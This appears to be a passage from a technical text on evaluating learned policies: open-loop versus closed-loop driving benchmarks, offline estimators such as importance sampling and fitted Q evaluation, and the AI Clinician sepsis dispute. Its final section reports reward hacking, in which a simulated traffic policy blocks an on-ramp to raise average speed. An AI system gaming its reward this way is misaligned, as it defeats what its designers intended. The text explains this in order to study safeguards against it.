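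NAVSIM's second version adds checks for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, and does not count a violation if the human driver committed it too. The planner must also produce a second plan, based on camera views from around the human's position four seconds later. These views show some situations slightly off the human's path, but they never show the result of the planner's own plan because the developers rendered them before the test.

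### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Several research groups have published results for the same planners on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA. Bench2Drive's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle (a factor of 0.6) and runs one red light (0.7) scores 42 out of 100.

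*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects results for seven planners and reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score, where −1 would be ideal. The values in the paper's table give only −0.14, and the correlation is +0.37 without TCP, the planner with both the highest error and the worst driving score. UniAD had the lowest error but scored 37.7, while the best planner scored 65.9, so choosing by displacement error would give a selection regret of 28.2 points.

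NAVSIM's score did much better. Its rank correlation with the driving score was 0.90 across eight planners:

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Collision avoidance (NC) | Progress (EP) | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
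| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

Choosing the planner with the highest NAVSIM score, DriveSuprim, would give a regret of 6.1 points. For comparison, a single planner's driving score varies by about 5 points between runs.

With only eight planners, the correlation of 0.90 has an approximate 95% interval from 0.5 to 0.98. Among the parts of the score, progress (EP) had the highest correlation with closed-loop driving (0.83) and collision avoidance (NC) the lowest (0.45), but their intervals overlap widely (about 0.3 to 0.97 and −0.4 to 0.9). All eight planners also score between 97.8 and 99.5 on collision avoidance, which leaves little variation to distinguish them. Multiplying just NC, drivable-area compliance (DAC) and EP gives the same correlation as the full formula, and so does adding DAC and EP, so we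 can't tell from these data which formula is best.

SafeDrive shows the largest inversion, ranking third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. It has the best results for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping its distance. Wang and colleagues argue that it drives too cautiously and loses closed-loop points for being slow. A slow car can miss a green light, wait through the red and eventually run out of time.

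Slow driving doesn't fit the data well as an explanation for SafeDrive's drop on Bench2Drive, though it is plausible in general. Bench2Drive has two scoring protocols, and the one used here leaves slow driving out of the driving score and relaxes the time limit. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than five of the other seven planners. The planners also differ in their networks, sensors and training data, any of which could explain the drop.

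Published results may also come from slightly different versions of a planner. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by running the same trained models on NAVSIM and in three closed-loop simulators. DrivoR had the best score on NAVSIM's first version but came fourth of six in every simulator. The comparison isn't entirely fair to DrivoR, because two of the models ahead of it had trained in one of the simulators. Gao and colleagues chose not to calculate a correlation because they had so few models.

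### Training on an open-loop score

An open-loop score can also stop predicting performance when developers train a planner to maximise it. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, trained an existing planner on human driving and then used reinforcement learning with a reward based on NAVSIM's score:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop score | 0.698 | 0.809 |
| Closed-loop success | 82.2% | 78.1% |
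| Closed-loop collisions | 4.4% | 12.2% |

They trace the problem to rewarding the whole planned path when the car follows only the first part of it. Suppose each four-second plan has the car speed up by 0.1 m/s in the first half second and slow down again later. This hardly affects the plan's score. But the car follows only the first half second before it plans again from the higher speed, so after ten seconds it is going 2 m/s too fast.

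Their remedy still uses recorded camera images but updates the car's position and speed according to the planner's own actions. The images don't need to change because the car stays close to its recorded position during a test of a few seconds. The remedy rewards the path that results from repeatedly carrying out the first part of each plan, and keeps changes in speed close to those of human drivers. Closed-loop success rose to 95.2%.

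Optimising displacement error can also lead to more at-fault failures. In the *Lao Siji* experiments, one variant imitated human recordings for longer and reached the lowest displacement error among related versions. It caused 18 more at-fault failures than its control, although the change in its overall score was within the margin of error.

### Scaling within one model family

Open-loop scores have performed better in comparisons of models that differ mainly in size or amount of training. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a study from the self-driving company Waymo, describes a series of models of increasing size that learned to predict traffic. The researchers adapted these models to drive a simulated car among replayed and learned traffic. Both the open-loop loss and the number of closed-loop failures fell along a power law as training compute increased. For failures,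 the law has the form

$$\eta(C)=aC^{b}+K$$

where *C* is the amount of compute, *b* is negative and *K* is the number of failures that remains however large *C* gets. If *b* were −0.2, ten times the compute would remove 37% of the failures above *K*. The study concludes that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) provides some support from another simulator. Closed-loop collisions, off-road driving and progress improved along similar curves as the training data grew, for both imitation and reinforcement learning models. The imitation models levelled off after about 20,000 scenes.

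But both measures improve with compute, so they may correlate for that reason alone, much as held-out error and success both varied with the number of demonstrations in Cowling's robot study. Waymo's result supports using the loss to predict whether a larger training run will improve closed-loop driving, but it doesn't show that the loss can identify the better of two equally large models.

Wang and colleagues cite the Waymo study as showing that the relationship between open-loop and closed-loop scores breaks down between different architectures. The study's scaling experiment varies the size of one series of models, so it can't show whether that happens. The Waymo study notes that earlier work compared different models with one another, and those comparisons, including the one on nuPlan, are better evidence for a breakdown between architectures.

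### A benchmark of turns

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether leading driving models could make an ordinary left or right turn. The 269 test turns come from HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey, three simulators that reconstruct scenes from real drives. A model passes if it completes the turn without leaving the road, stalling or causing a collision. Running a red light doesn't count as a failure.

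The open-loop comparison used 2,406 moments from NAVSIM in which the human driver turned at least 30° within four seconds. To succeed, a plan had to make at least half of the human's turn in the same direction and pass checks for collisions, road departure, driving direction and traffic lights. The four released models tested this way succeeded on 86 to 95% of these moments. In closed loop, the same four models passed only 9 to 68% of the turns.

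| Model | NAVSIM score, second version | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| UniAD | – | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

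NAVSIM's turns are easy for several reasons. In about half of them, the car is already turning, and almost every planner keeps turning. The navigation command comes from the route the human went on to take, so it nearly always gives the right direction. Even a planner that misses the start of a turn loses little, because a car that drives straight often stays on the road for the next four seconds. When Gao and colleagues removed the route from garage's inputs, its NAVSIM score fell by less than 0.5 points, but its pass rate on closed-loop turns fell by 7 to 29 percentage points.

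The failures are mostly specific to turns. WA-JEPA, DrivoR and garage passed between 33% and 41% of turns on Odyssey but completed at least 87% of equally long stretches of straight road. Since most driving is on straight road, an average over a whole route can hide the problem. Only about a tenth of the failures were collisions with another vehicle, so other traffic isn't the main cause.

Gao and colleagues checked whether the point two seconds ahead on the garage model's plan lay within a one-metre corridor around the human's path. Inside junctions, the point fell outside the corridor on 2 to 3% of frames when the plan started from the human's recorded positions, and on 12% when garage was driving and planned from its own positions.

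Unrealistic images don't seem to explain this. Garage's plans from recorded positions were about equally reliable with real and rendered images. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that three planners had nearly the same displacement error on real images as on HUGSIM's reconstructions. UniAD's error became much larger once it drove by itself.

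### Rotating the car and correcting the plan

On HUGSIM, Gao and colleagues started each turn from eight slightly different positions, angles or speeds. For most models, 23 to 41% of the turns had mixed results, with the model passing from some starts and failing from others. The approach to the junction usually didn't show which starts would fail. Ten metres before the junction, four starts in five had a heading within 2° of the successful ones, and two in five of these still failed. Five metres inside the junction, the failing car was further from the human driver's heading than the successful car in 82% of comparisons.

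To test whether heading errors cause failures, they took turns that a model normally passed and rotated the car by 4° as it entered the junction:

| Model and simulator | Turns failed after rotation towards the inside | Turns failed after rotation towards the outside |
|---|---|---|
| garage, AlpaSim | 3 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Gao and colleagues' own policy, AlpaSim | 5 of 27 | 0 of 26 |
| WA-JEPA, HUGSIM | 0 of 44 | 14 of 44 |

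Moving the car sideways by 5 cm instead caused only one failure in 176 runs. A small heading error can therefore make a model fail a turn, but models still complete most turns despite such an error. The direction of error that causes failures differs between models.

The opposite experiment started from failed turns. The researchers rotated each of the model's plans to compensate for the car's heading error relative to the human's path, typically by 0.7° on AlpaSim and 1.8° on Odyssey. This fixed 36 of 71 failed turns, while rotations of the same size in random directions fixed only 3. The result shows that about half of these failures happened because the model corrected its heading too little or not at all, which a displacement error of a few centimetres would hardly reflect. The method isn't a practical remedy, because a car on the road has no human path to compare itself with.

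### Training on the policy's own states

Gao and colleagues then tried to teach openpilot to turn at junctions. Openpilot is an open-source driver-assistance model that keeps its lane and follows the car ahead but wasn't designed to turn. They trained only 5% of its parameters, first on recordings of human driving and then with DAgger. During the DAgger stage, the policy drove in AlpaSim, and an automatic teacher with access to the map labelled the states it reached with a path back to the lane.

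| Share of turns passed | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original openpilot model | 19% | 11% | 3% |
| After both stages | 76% | 56% | 47% |

On AlpaSim, training on human recordings raised the pass rate from 19% to 51%, and the closed-loop stage produced the rest of the gain. That stage also added rules for controlling speed, but removing them didn't measurably change the number of turns passed on AlpaSim or Odyssey. Leaving out the samples from the policy's own states lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points in each simulator. The policy improved even in the two simulators where it hadn't trained in closed loop.

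More data about recovering from errors didn't further improve normal driving. The researchers pushed the car off its line near junctions and trained the policy to return. It then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes on AlpaSim, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without the new data. But without pushes, it passed no more turns than that version, and its pass rate on HUGSIM was 17 percentage points lower. One reason was that it had learned to rely more on the supplied route, which can be several metres off the lane on Odyssey.

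This model's NAVSIM score did rise with the improvement, from 80.5 to 88.7 over its full training. But the final score is still slightly below AutoVLA's 89.2, even though AutoVLA passes only 19% of the turns on AlpaSim and 13% on Odyssey.

### Disagreement between simulators

The correlation between an open-loop score and closed-loop performance can change sign depending on the simulator. Among the four released models with a second-version NAVSIM score, the rank correlation between that score and turns passed is −1 on AlpaSim, −0.4 on Odyssey and +0.8 on HUGSIM. Four models are too few for a reliable correlation, but AlpaSim and HUGSIM also rank all six released models in roughly opposite orders by turns passed, with a rank correlation of −0.84.

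One reason is that developers choose and train models with a particular simulator in mind. The five models with such a "home" simulator, including Gao and colleagues' own, passed an average of 64% of turns there and 36% in the other two. Garage, for example, was trained in AlpaSim, which contributes to the perfect reversal there. Chance also plays a part. HUGSIM's 99 turns come from only 22 places, and just 4 of the 21 pairs of models differ clearly in how many turns they pass.

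The simulators also test different things. HUGSIM adds vehicles to 81% of its scenarios, so its overall score mostly reflects how a model reacts to them. A replay of the human drive gets 88 out of 100 in scenarios without added vehicles and 15 in scenarios with them. Garage and WA-JEPA both have an overall score of 46, although WA-JEPA passes 68% of the turns and garage 51%. On AlpaSim, the other cars replay their recorded movements, so they can hit a cautious car from behind. Odyssey doesn't end a run after a collision, which favours models that keep going.

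Even the controller, the software that converts a planned path into steering, can affect closed-loop results. Gao and colleagues took 12 Odyssey turns that their policy normally passed and replaced Odyssey's controller with one similar to AlpaSim's. The unchanged policy then passed only six.

These results support using open-loop driving scores to track progress as one model grows or trains on more data, and using a score like NAVSIM's to reject a planner that drives off the road even when it starts from the human driver's positions. The scores are much less reliable for choosing between leading planners of different designs, whose NAVSIM scores often differ by only a few points, or for judging a planner that has trained on the score itself. For those decisions, developers need closed-loop tests, preferably in more than one simulator, including one the planner didn't train in. Gao and colleagues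 also recommend reporting success separately for each manoeuvre, since two planners with the same overall score can differ widely in how well they turn.

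## Estimating returns from logged data

A hospital can't simply test an untried treatment policy on patients, and it may not have a reliable simulator. But its records show both what the doctors did and what happened to each patient. Offline policy evaluation uses these logged outcomes to estimate the return a candidate policy would have achieved. The policy that produced the log, here called the logged policy, can be a person, a rule or a mixture of the two.

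An accurate return estimate could show that a candidate policy is better than the logged policy, which no agreement score can do. But it is hard to get an accurate estimate from a log of a different policy's decisions.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives more weight to episodes that the candidate would have been more likely to produce than the logged policy was. For *N* episodes with returns *R*<sub>*n*</sub>, the estimate is

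$$\hat J_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_nR_n,\qquad w_n=\prod_{t=1}^{T_n}\frac{\pi(a_{n,t}\mid s_{n,t})}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_{n,t}\mid s_{n,t})}$$

The method needs the states, actions and returns in the log, and the probability with which the logged policy chose each action.

Suppose a clinic gives each of 100 patients drug A with probability 80% and drug B with probability 20%, and the candidate policy always gives B. Patients who got A have a weight of 0, and patients who got B have a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. If 20 patients got B and 12 of them recovered, the estimated recovery rate is 12 × 5/100 = 60%.

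The estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one sample. If 25 patients happened to get B and 22 recovered, it would be 110%. Weighted importance sampling avoids impossible results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of *N*:

$$\hat J_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_n w_nR_n}{\sum_n w_n}$$

This gives 110/125 = 88%, but the estimate is somewhat biased in small samples. If only one patient got B, the estimate would be that patient's result.

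### Agreement as a condition of precision

If the candidate is deterministic, an episode counts only if the logged policy took the candidate's action at every step. All other episodes have a weight of zero. If matches at different steps are independent, the usable share of the log falls quickly with the length of the episode:

| Match rate per step | 5-step episodes that match throughout | 20-step episodes that match throughout |
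|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |

At a match rate of 70%, only about 8 of 10,000 20-step episodes would help to estimate the candidate's return. The match rate therefore affects how precisely a developer can estimate the return, even though it is a poor indicator of how high the return is. The policies that differ most from the logged one are the hardest to evaluate, including any that perform much better.

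Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured this on records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They trained a policy to choose doses every four hours and evaluated it on 3,855 other patients. On average, only 25 of them had received the recommended doses throughout. A policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

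The 25 matching patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients, because there are fewer chances to disagree with the policy in a short stay. Unweighted estimates of the policy's value were wrong by many orders of magnitude on a scale from −100 to +100. Gottesman and colleagues suggest evaluating policies that assign some probability to several actions, which leaves more episodes with a weight above zero.

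For such policies, the effective sample size shows how much of the log the estimate really uses:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

The effective sample size of 100 equally weighted episodes is 100, but it falls to about 4 if one episode has a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1.

### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation doesn't need whole episodes to match. It learns a function *q*(*s*, *a*), the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the candidate afterwards. As Pavse and Hanna (2023) set out in *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation*, training minimises

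$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(r_i+\gamma\,\bar q\big(s_i',\pi(s_i')\big)-q(s_i,a_i)\Big)^2$$

Each of the *M* records contains a state, an action, a reward *r* and the next state *s*′. The discount γ is 1 if later rewards count in full, and *q̄* is a slightly older copy of *q*. The estimated return is the average of *q* over the starting states, with the candidate choosing the first action. The method doesn't need the logged policy's probabilities.

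Suppose the log for the house plant covers two weeks. In the first, the sitter waters from Monday to Wednesday and then stops. In the second, the sitter skips Monday and waters from Tuesday to Friday. Both weeks earn 9 points. The candidate waters every day, which the sitter did in neither week, so importance sampling gives both weeks zero weight and has no data left for estimating the candidate's return.

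Fitted Q evaluation can combine the two weeks. The second week shows that watering moist soil on Friday is worth 2 points. Doing so on Thursday earns 2 points and leaves the soil moist for Friday, so it is worth 4. The same calculation gives 6 for Wednesday and, with the first week's records, 8 for Tuesday and 10 for Monday. The estimate of 10 is the daily waterer's true return and is higher than the return of either recorded week.

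The method fails where the log has gaps. If nobody had ever watered moist soil on a Thursday, a neural network would estimate the value of doing so from other days. Any error in this estimate would then carry back to the estimates for Wednesday, Tuesday and Monday.

Training a candidate to seek high values makes this worse, because the candidate tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated. Paine and colleagues trained policies with D4PG, an algorithm that doesn't keep a policy close to the logged one. On tasks with a simulated humanoid, D4PG's policies had the highest value estimates from training but performed the worst. Re-estimating the values with fitted Q evaluation reduced the error but didn't remove it.

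Another family of methods, marginalised importance sampling, also uses parts of episodes. It weights each recorded state and action by how much more often the candidate would produce that pair than the logged policy did. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) explains that this avoids multiplying many ratios together, but the developer has to estimate the weights from the log.

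### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation starts from a model's predictions and uses importance weights to correct them. For a single decision, the formula is

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[q\big(s_n,\pi(s_n)\big)+w_n\big(R_n-q(s_n,a_n)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose a model predicts that 70% of the clinic's patients would recover on drug B. That implies 14 recoveries among the 20 patients who got B, but only 12 recovered. The correction is 5 × (12 − 14)/100 = −0.1, which lowers the estimate to 60%. If the model had predicted 60%, the correction would have been zero whatever the weights were. The estimate is therefore right on average if either the model or the probabilities are right, which is why the method is called doubly robust.

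*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extended the idea to sequences of decisions by applying the correction at each step, from the last to the first:

$$D_t=q\big(s_t,\pi(s_t)\big)+\rho_t\big(r_t+\gamma D_{t+1}-q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Here ρ<sub>*t*</sub> is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at step *t*. The estimate is unbiased if the probabilities are correct, and usually has lower variance than importance sampling alone.

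A doubly robust estimate still fails when both its model and its weights are wrong, and the weights can't correct much of the model's error when few episodes match the policy being evaluated. In the sepsis experiment, a weighted doubly robust estimate suggested that the learned policy was better than the doctors, but Gottesman and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared when they used weights without a model. The model was too optimistic. Used alone, it gave the learned policy a value of about 70, which would require that no patient died and that stays were about half their actual length.

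### Coverage, recorded causes and the right reward

All these methods need coverage, meaning that the log contains the actions the candidate would take in the states it would reach. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that evaluating a policy requires data only along that policy's path, while finding the best policy requires data along the best policy's path, which nobody knows in advance.

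The log must also record whatever influenced both the decision and the outcome. Suppose a doctor gives a stronger drug to patients who look grey, and grey patients die more often. If the records don't mention skin colour, the drug will seem to cause deaths. No statistical test on the log can rule out an unrecorded influence like this, so researchers have to rely on experts who know what doctors consider.

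Finally, the reward has to measure what the operator wants. An estimate of clicks can be accurate even though the company cares about sales. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) warns against choosing between reward definitions by their offline scores. If a campaign earns 0.3 clicks and 0.05 sales per customer, the higher number doesn't make clicks the better reward.

An agreement score correctly measures agreement without any of these assumptions, but using it to predict the return requires them or others like them.

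### Evidence on ranking

An estimate can be inaccurate and still be useful for choosing a policy. If every estimate is 20 points too high, the estimates still rank the policies correctly.

Choosing well matters because no training method is always best. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) found that the best algorithm varied by task and that tuning the settings changed how the algorithms ranked.

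Early results were encouraging for policies that resemble the logged one. Paine and colleagues trained 256 policies on each of ten simulated tasks, using three algorithms. For behaviour cloning and CRR, which keep the policy close to the logged one, the rank correlation between fitted Q estimates and true returns was above 0.9 on most tasks. Choosing the best of the top five policies by estimate often gave a regret close to zero. The rank correlation was low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks, and also when all three algorithms were pooled, so the estimates would have been much less useful for comparing very different kinds of policy.

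*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) tested more estimators on a benchmark called DOPE, which has two groups of tasks. In the first, the logs cover many situations and the candidates learned from those same logs. In the second, the logs come from sources such as human operators or random exploration, and most candidates learned separately, so they resemble the logged policies less. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first group and 0.25 in the second. No method was close to perfect in either group.

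The best estimator depended on the task and the measure. In the first group, fitted Q evaluation and learned simulators did much better overall than importance sampling. In the second group, one version of fitted Q evaluation had the lowest regret, but importance sampling and doubly robust estimation had higher rank correlations. When a four-legged robot navigated a maze, importance sampling was the only method whose correlation was consistently above zero.

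On tasks where fitted Q evaluation did poorly, it greatly overestimated bad policies. When a learned simulator failed, it tended to give all policies similar values. Overestimation is more dangerous for a developer who deploys the top-ranked policy, because with similar values the developer can at least see that the estimates don't separate the candidates.

Newer estimators have improved on these results. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) describes energy-based transition models, a type of learned simulator, as the state of the art on DOPE.

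### Choosing an estimator

A developer still has to decide which estimate to believe. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) applied two methods to four policies for looking up the rules on insurance approval:

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Fitted Q evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.012 | −0.34 |
| IQL | −0.021 | −0.17 |
| CQL | −0.055 | −2.22 |
| Behaviour cloning | −0.084 | −2.41 |

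Higher values are better. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.8, but they disagree about the best policy.

The same problem arises within fitted Q evaluation, since different network sizes and settings give different estimates. When outcomes are random, choosing the version with the lowest squared error on held-out records, computed with the training formula above, can reject the correct version.

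Suppose a patient has an equal chance of getting better, which is worth 10 points, or worse, which is worth 0. The true values are 5 before the outcome and 10 or 0 after it. Each prediction is compared with the next one, and the last with the points received. The first true value is always off by 5, for a squared error of 25, and the second is always right, so the average is 12.5. Suppose a faulty version gives 5 before the outcome and 7.5 or 2.5 after it. Every prediction is then off by 2.5, so the average squared error is only 6.25, which is lower because the faulty values vary less.

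In October 2026, van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, proposed comparing the versions in pairs. For versions *i* and *j*, the basic score is

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(q_i-q_j\big)(s_t,a_t)\,\Big(q_i(s_t,a_t)-r_t-\gamma\,q_i\big(s_t',\pi(s_t')\big)\Big)\right|$$

The second bracket is the prediction error. Because the formula doesn't square it, random errors above and below the true value cancel. In the example, the correct version scores 0 and the faulty one about 3.1. The full method subtracts a penalty based on the size of the difference between the two versions, then picks the version with the lowest worst-case score against any other version.

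Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the data, the chosen version is nearly as accurate as the best one available. In tests, their method was often more accurate than an earlier tournament method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and about as accurate on DOPE. But if all the versions are poor because the log lacks coverage, the method can only pick the best of them.

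### Signs that a log can be trusted

In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) studied single decisions, such as which 10% of customers should receive an offer. The simulated logging policies were known, so Li could vary how often they took the candidate's action.

As this agreement fell, the effective sample size dropped from 56% to 19% of the data, and the share of test settings in which importance sampling failed rose from 8% to 32%. This happened even though every logging probability was at least 2%, so no weight exceeded 50. Each episode had only one step, so the failures can't come from multiplying ratios across steps.

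Not knowing the probabilities caused a larger problem. Most organisations don't record them, so researchers usually train a model to imitate the logged policy and use that model's probabilities instead. Using estimated probabilities raised importance sampling's failure rate from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%, but hardly affected doubly robust estimation.

Estimated probabilities can also make the warning signs misleading. With exact probabilities, a low effective sample size identified unreliable settings fairly well. When one setting had failed and another hadn't, the failed one had the lower effective sample size 85% of the time. With a poor probability model, that fell to 5%, so the failed setting usually looked safer. This can happen when the model makes the logged policy look more random than it was, which hides the extreme weights.

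Even with exact probabilities, the effective sample size was better for comparing logs than for comparing candidates on one log, and most developers need the second comparison. Li also found that estimates were too optimistic when the same data served to train and evaluate a policy. Training on one part of the data and evaluating on another reduced this bias by 58 to 92%, but the resulting estimate applies to the training procedure, not to the policy trained on all the data.

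### The AI Clinician

These problems occur together in sepsis treatment. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but the best doses are uncertain. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The system learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. Every four hours, it assigns a patient to one of 750 states and recommends one of 25 dose combinations. The return is +100 if the patient survives for 90 days and −100 otherwise.

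Two kinds of evidence supported it. Weighted importance sampling gave it a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. The other evidence was based on agreement: in records from other hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the recommended ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care*, a later review, took this pattern as a sign that AI dosing could improve outcomes far beyond what a clinician's own experience allows.

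But the pattern can appear even if the recommendations are harmful. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and half severely ill. A high dose makes no difference to the mild cases, of whom 10% die, but lowers mortality among the severe cases from 50% to 40%. Doctors give it to 100 of the mild cases and 400 of the severe ones. A policy that never recommends a high dose would then get this result:

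| Doctor's choice | Mild cases | Severe cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the policy (no high dose) | 400 | 100 | 90 | 18% |
| Disagrees with the policy (high dose) | 100 | 400 | 170 | 34% |

Patients whose treatment matched the policy died about half as often as other patients, but following the policy for everyone would have caused 40 more deaths. Illness severity is a confounder because it affects both the dose and the outcome.

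Gottesman and colleagues had shown this on real records a few months before the AI Clinician paper appeared. (Komorowski and two of his co-authors worked on both papers.) They plotted mortality against the gap between the dose each patient received and the dose a learned policy recommended. The curve was U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the gap was zero. The curves for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors all three were indistinguishable.

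The dose grouping explains why even random recommendations worked. Most patients receive small doses and a few receive very large ones, so with five dose levels, all but the highest are close to zero on the scale of the plot. The gap therefore mostly measures how much of the drug the patient received, and sicker patients receive more.

### Objections and reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, criticised the importance-sampling evidence. In the AI Clinician paper's results, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. Jeter and colleagues argued that the method ignores difficult cases. If a very sick patient dies despite good treatment, the death lowers the doctors' score but barely affects the score of a policy that would have treated the patient differently, because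 the patient's weight in that policy's estimate is near zero.

They also objected to the four-hour intervals. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same interval, the average for that interval can look normal. The system could then learn to give the drug to patients with normal blood pressure. The reward also counts only survival, so it gives no direct credit for keeping blood pressure at a safe level.

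Jeter and colleagues built their own version, which recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of low blood pressure. This is weaker evidence because they used different patients and one-hour intervals.

In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the estimate for the no-drug policy comes only from the healthiest patients, but said that this doesn't apply to the AI Clinician, which recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. They also pointed out that it chooses only among actions that doctors took reasonably often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched its recommendation.

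The reply is convincing about the no-drug policy, but it doesn't show that the AI Clinician's estimate is sound. Actions that are common at each step can still form a rare sequence. Even if half of all doctors chose the recommended doses at every step, only one 13-step stay in 8,192 would match throughout. A policy can also favour unusual patients without resembling the no-drug policy, as the 25 short-stay patients in the earlier experiment suggest.

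Komorowski and colleagues also reported that their model of patients predicted 22.47% mortality under the doctors' treatment, compared with the actual 22.5%. This check is useful, but it doesn't test the model on the doses the AI Clinician would choose instead.

Their case about the reward is stronger. They cited trials in which treatments improved short-term measures, such as blood pressure, but worsened survival. Rewarding those measures could therefore train a policy to harm patients.

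They also acknowledged that the dose plot averages the gap over a patient's stay, so a patient who got a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match. The pooled price mixes in the hotel study hid errors in the same way. Adding up the absolute gaps gave a different result. Komorowski and colleagues stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and far from ready for use on patients.

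### Evaluations since

In 2019, Oberst and Sontag tested offline estimates using a simplified simulator of sepsis. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) reports that weighted importance sampling and a learned model both gave optimistic estimates for a new policy, which did poorly when the researchers ran it in the simulator.

The older kind of evidence has persisted. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) supports a new model partly by showing that mortality was mostly lower where doctors' doses were close to the model's. Other studies report several estimators. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses a learned simulator, fitted Q evaluation, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimate. This guards against the faults of any one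 method, but all four depend on the same records. If those records leave out something that influenced the doctors, all four can be wrong in the same direction.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* showed doctors the AI Clinician's recommendations for 24 patient scenarios and measured how the recommendations affected what they prescribed. In October 2026, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* reported a similar study of critical-care physicians. The later study counts a treatment as optimal if experts rated it highest for that patient, so the physicians' scores also measure agreement with a reference policy, in this case the experts.

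Neither study measured whether patients lived longer. The June 2026 review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* still calls for prospective evaluation, in which researchers follow new patients, before hospitals deploy such systems.

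## Closeness to a trusted policy as a safeguard

Keeping a candidate close to the logged policy makes its return easier to estimate, and developers also do it during training to prevent harm. The reward they train on usually leaves out something they care about, and a policy can score well by exploiting that gap, which researchers call reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated highway where the policy controls a few of the cars. The designers wanted short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. The policy learned to stop a car on the on-ramp permanently, so the cars behind it never reached the highway and the traffic there kept moving fast.

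The usual safeguard subtracts a penalty for departing from a trusted policy:

$$\max_\pi\ \tilde J(\pi)-\lambda\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

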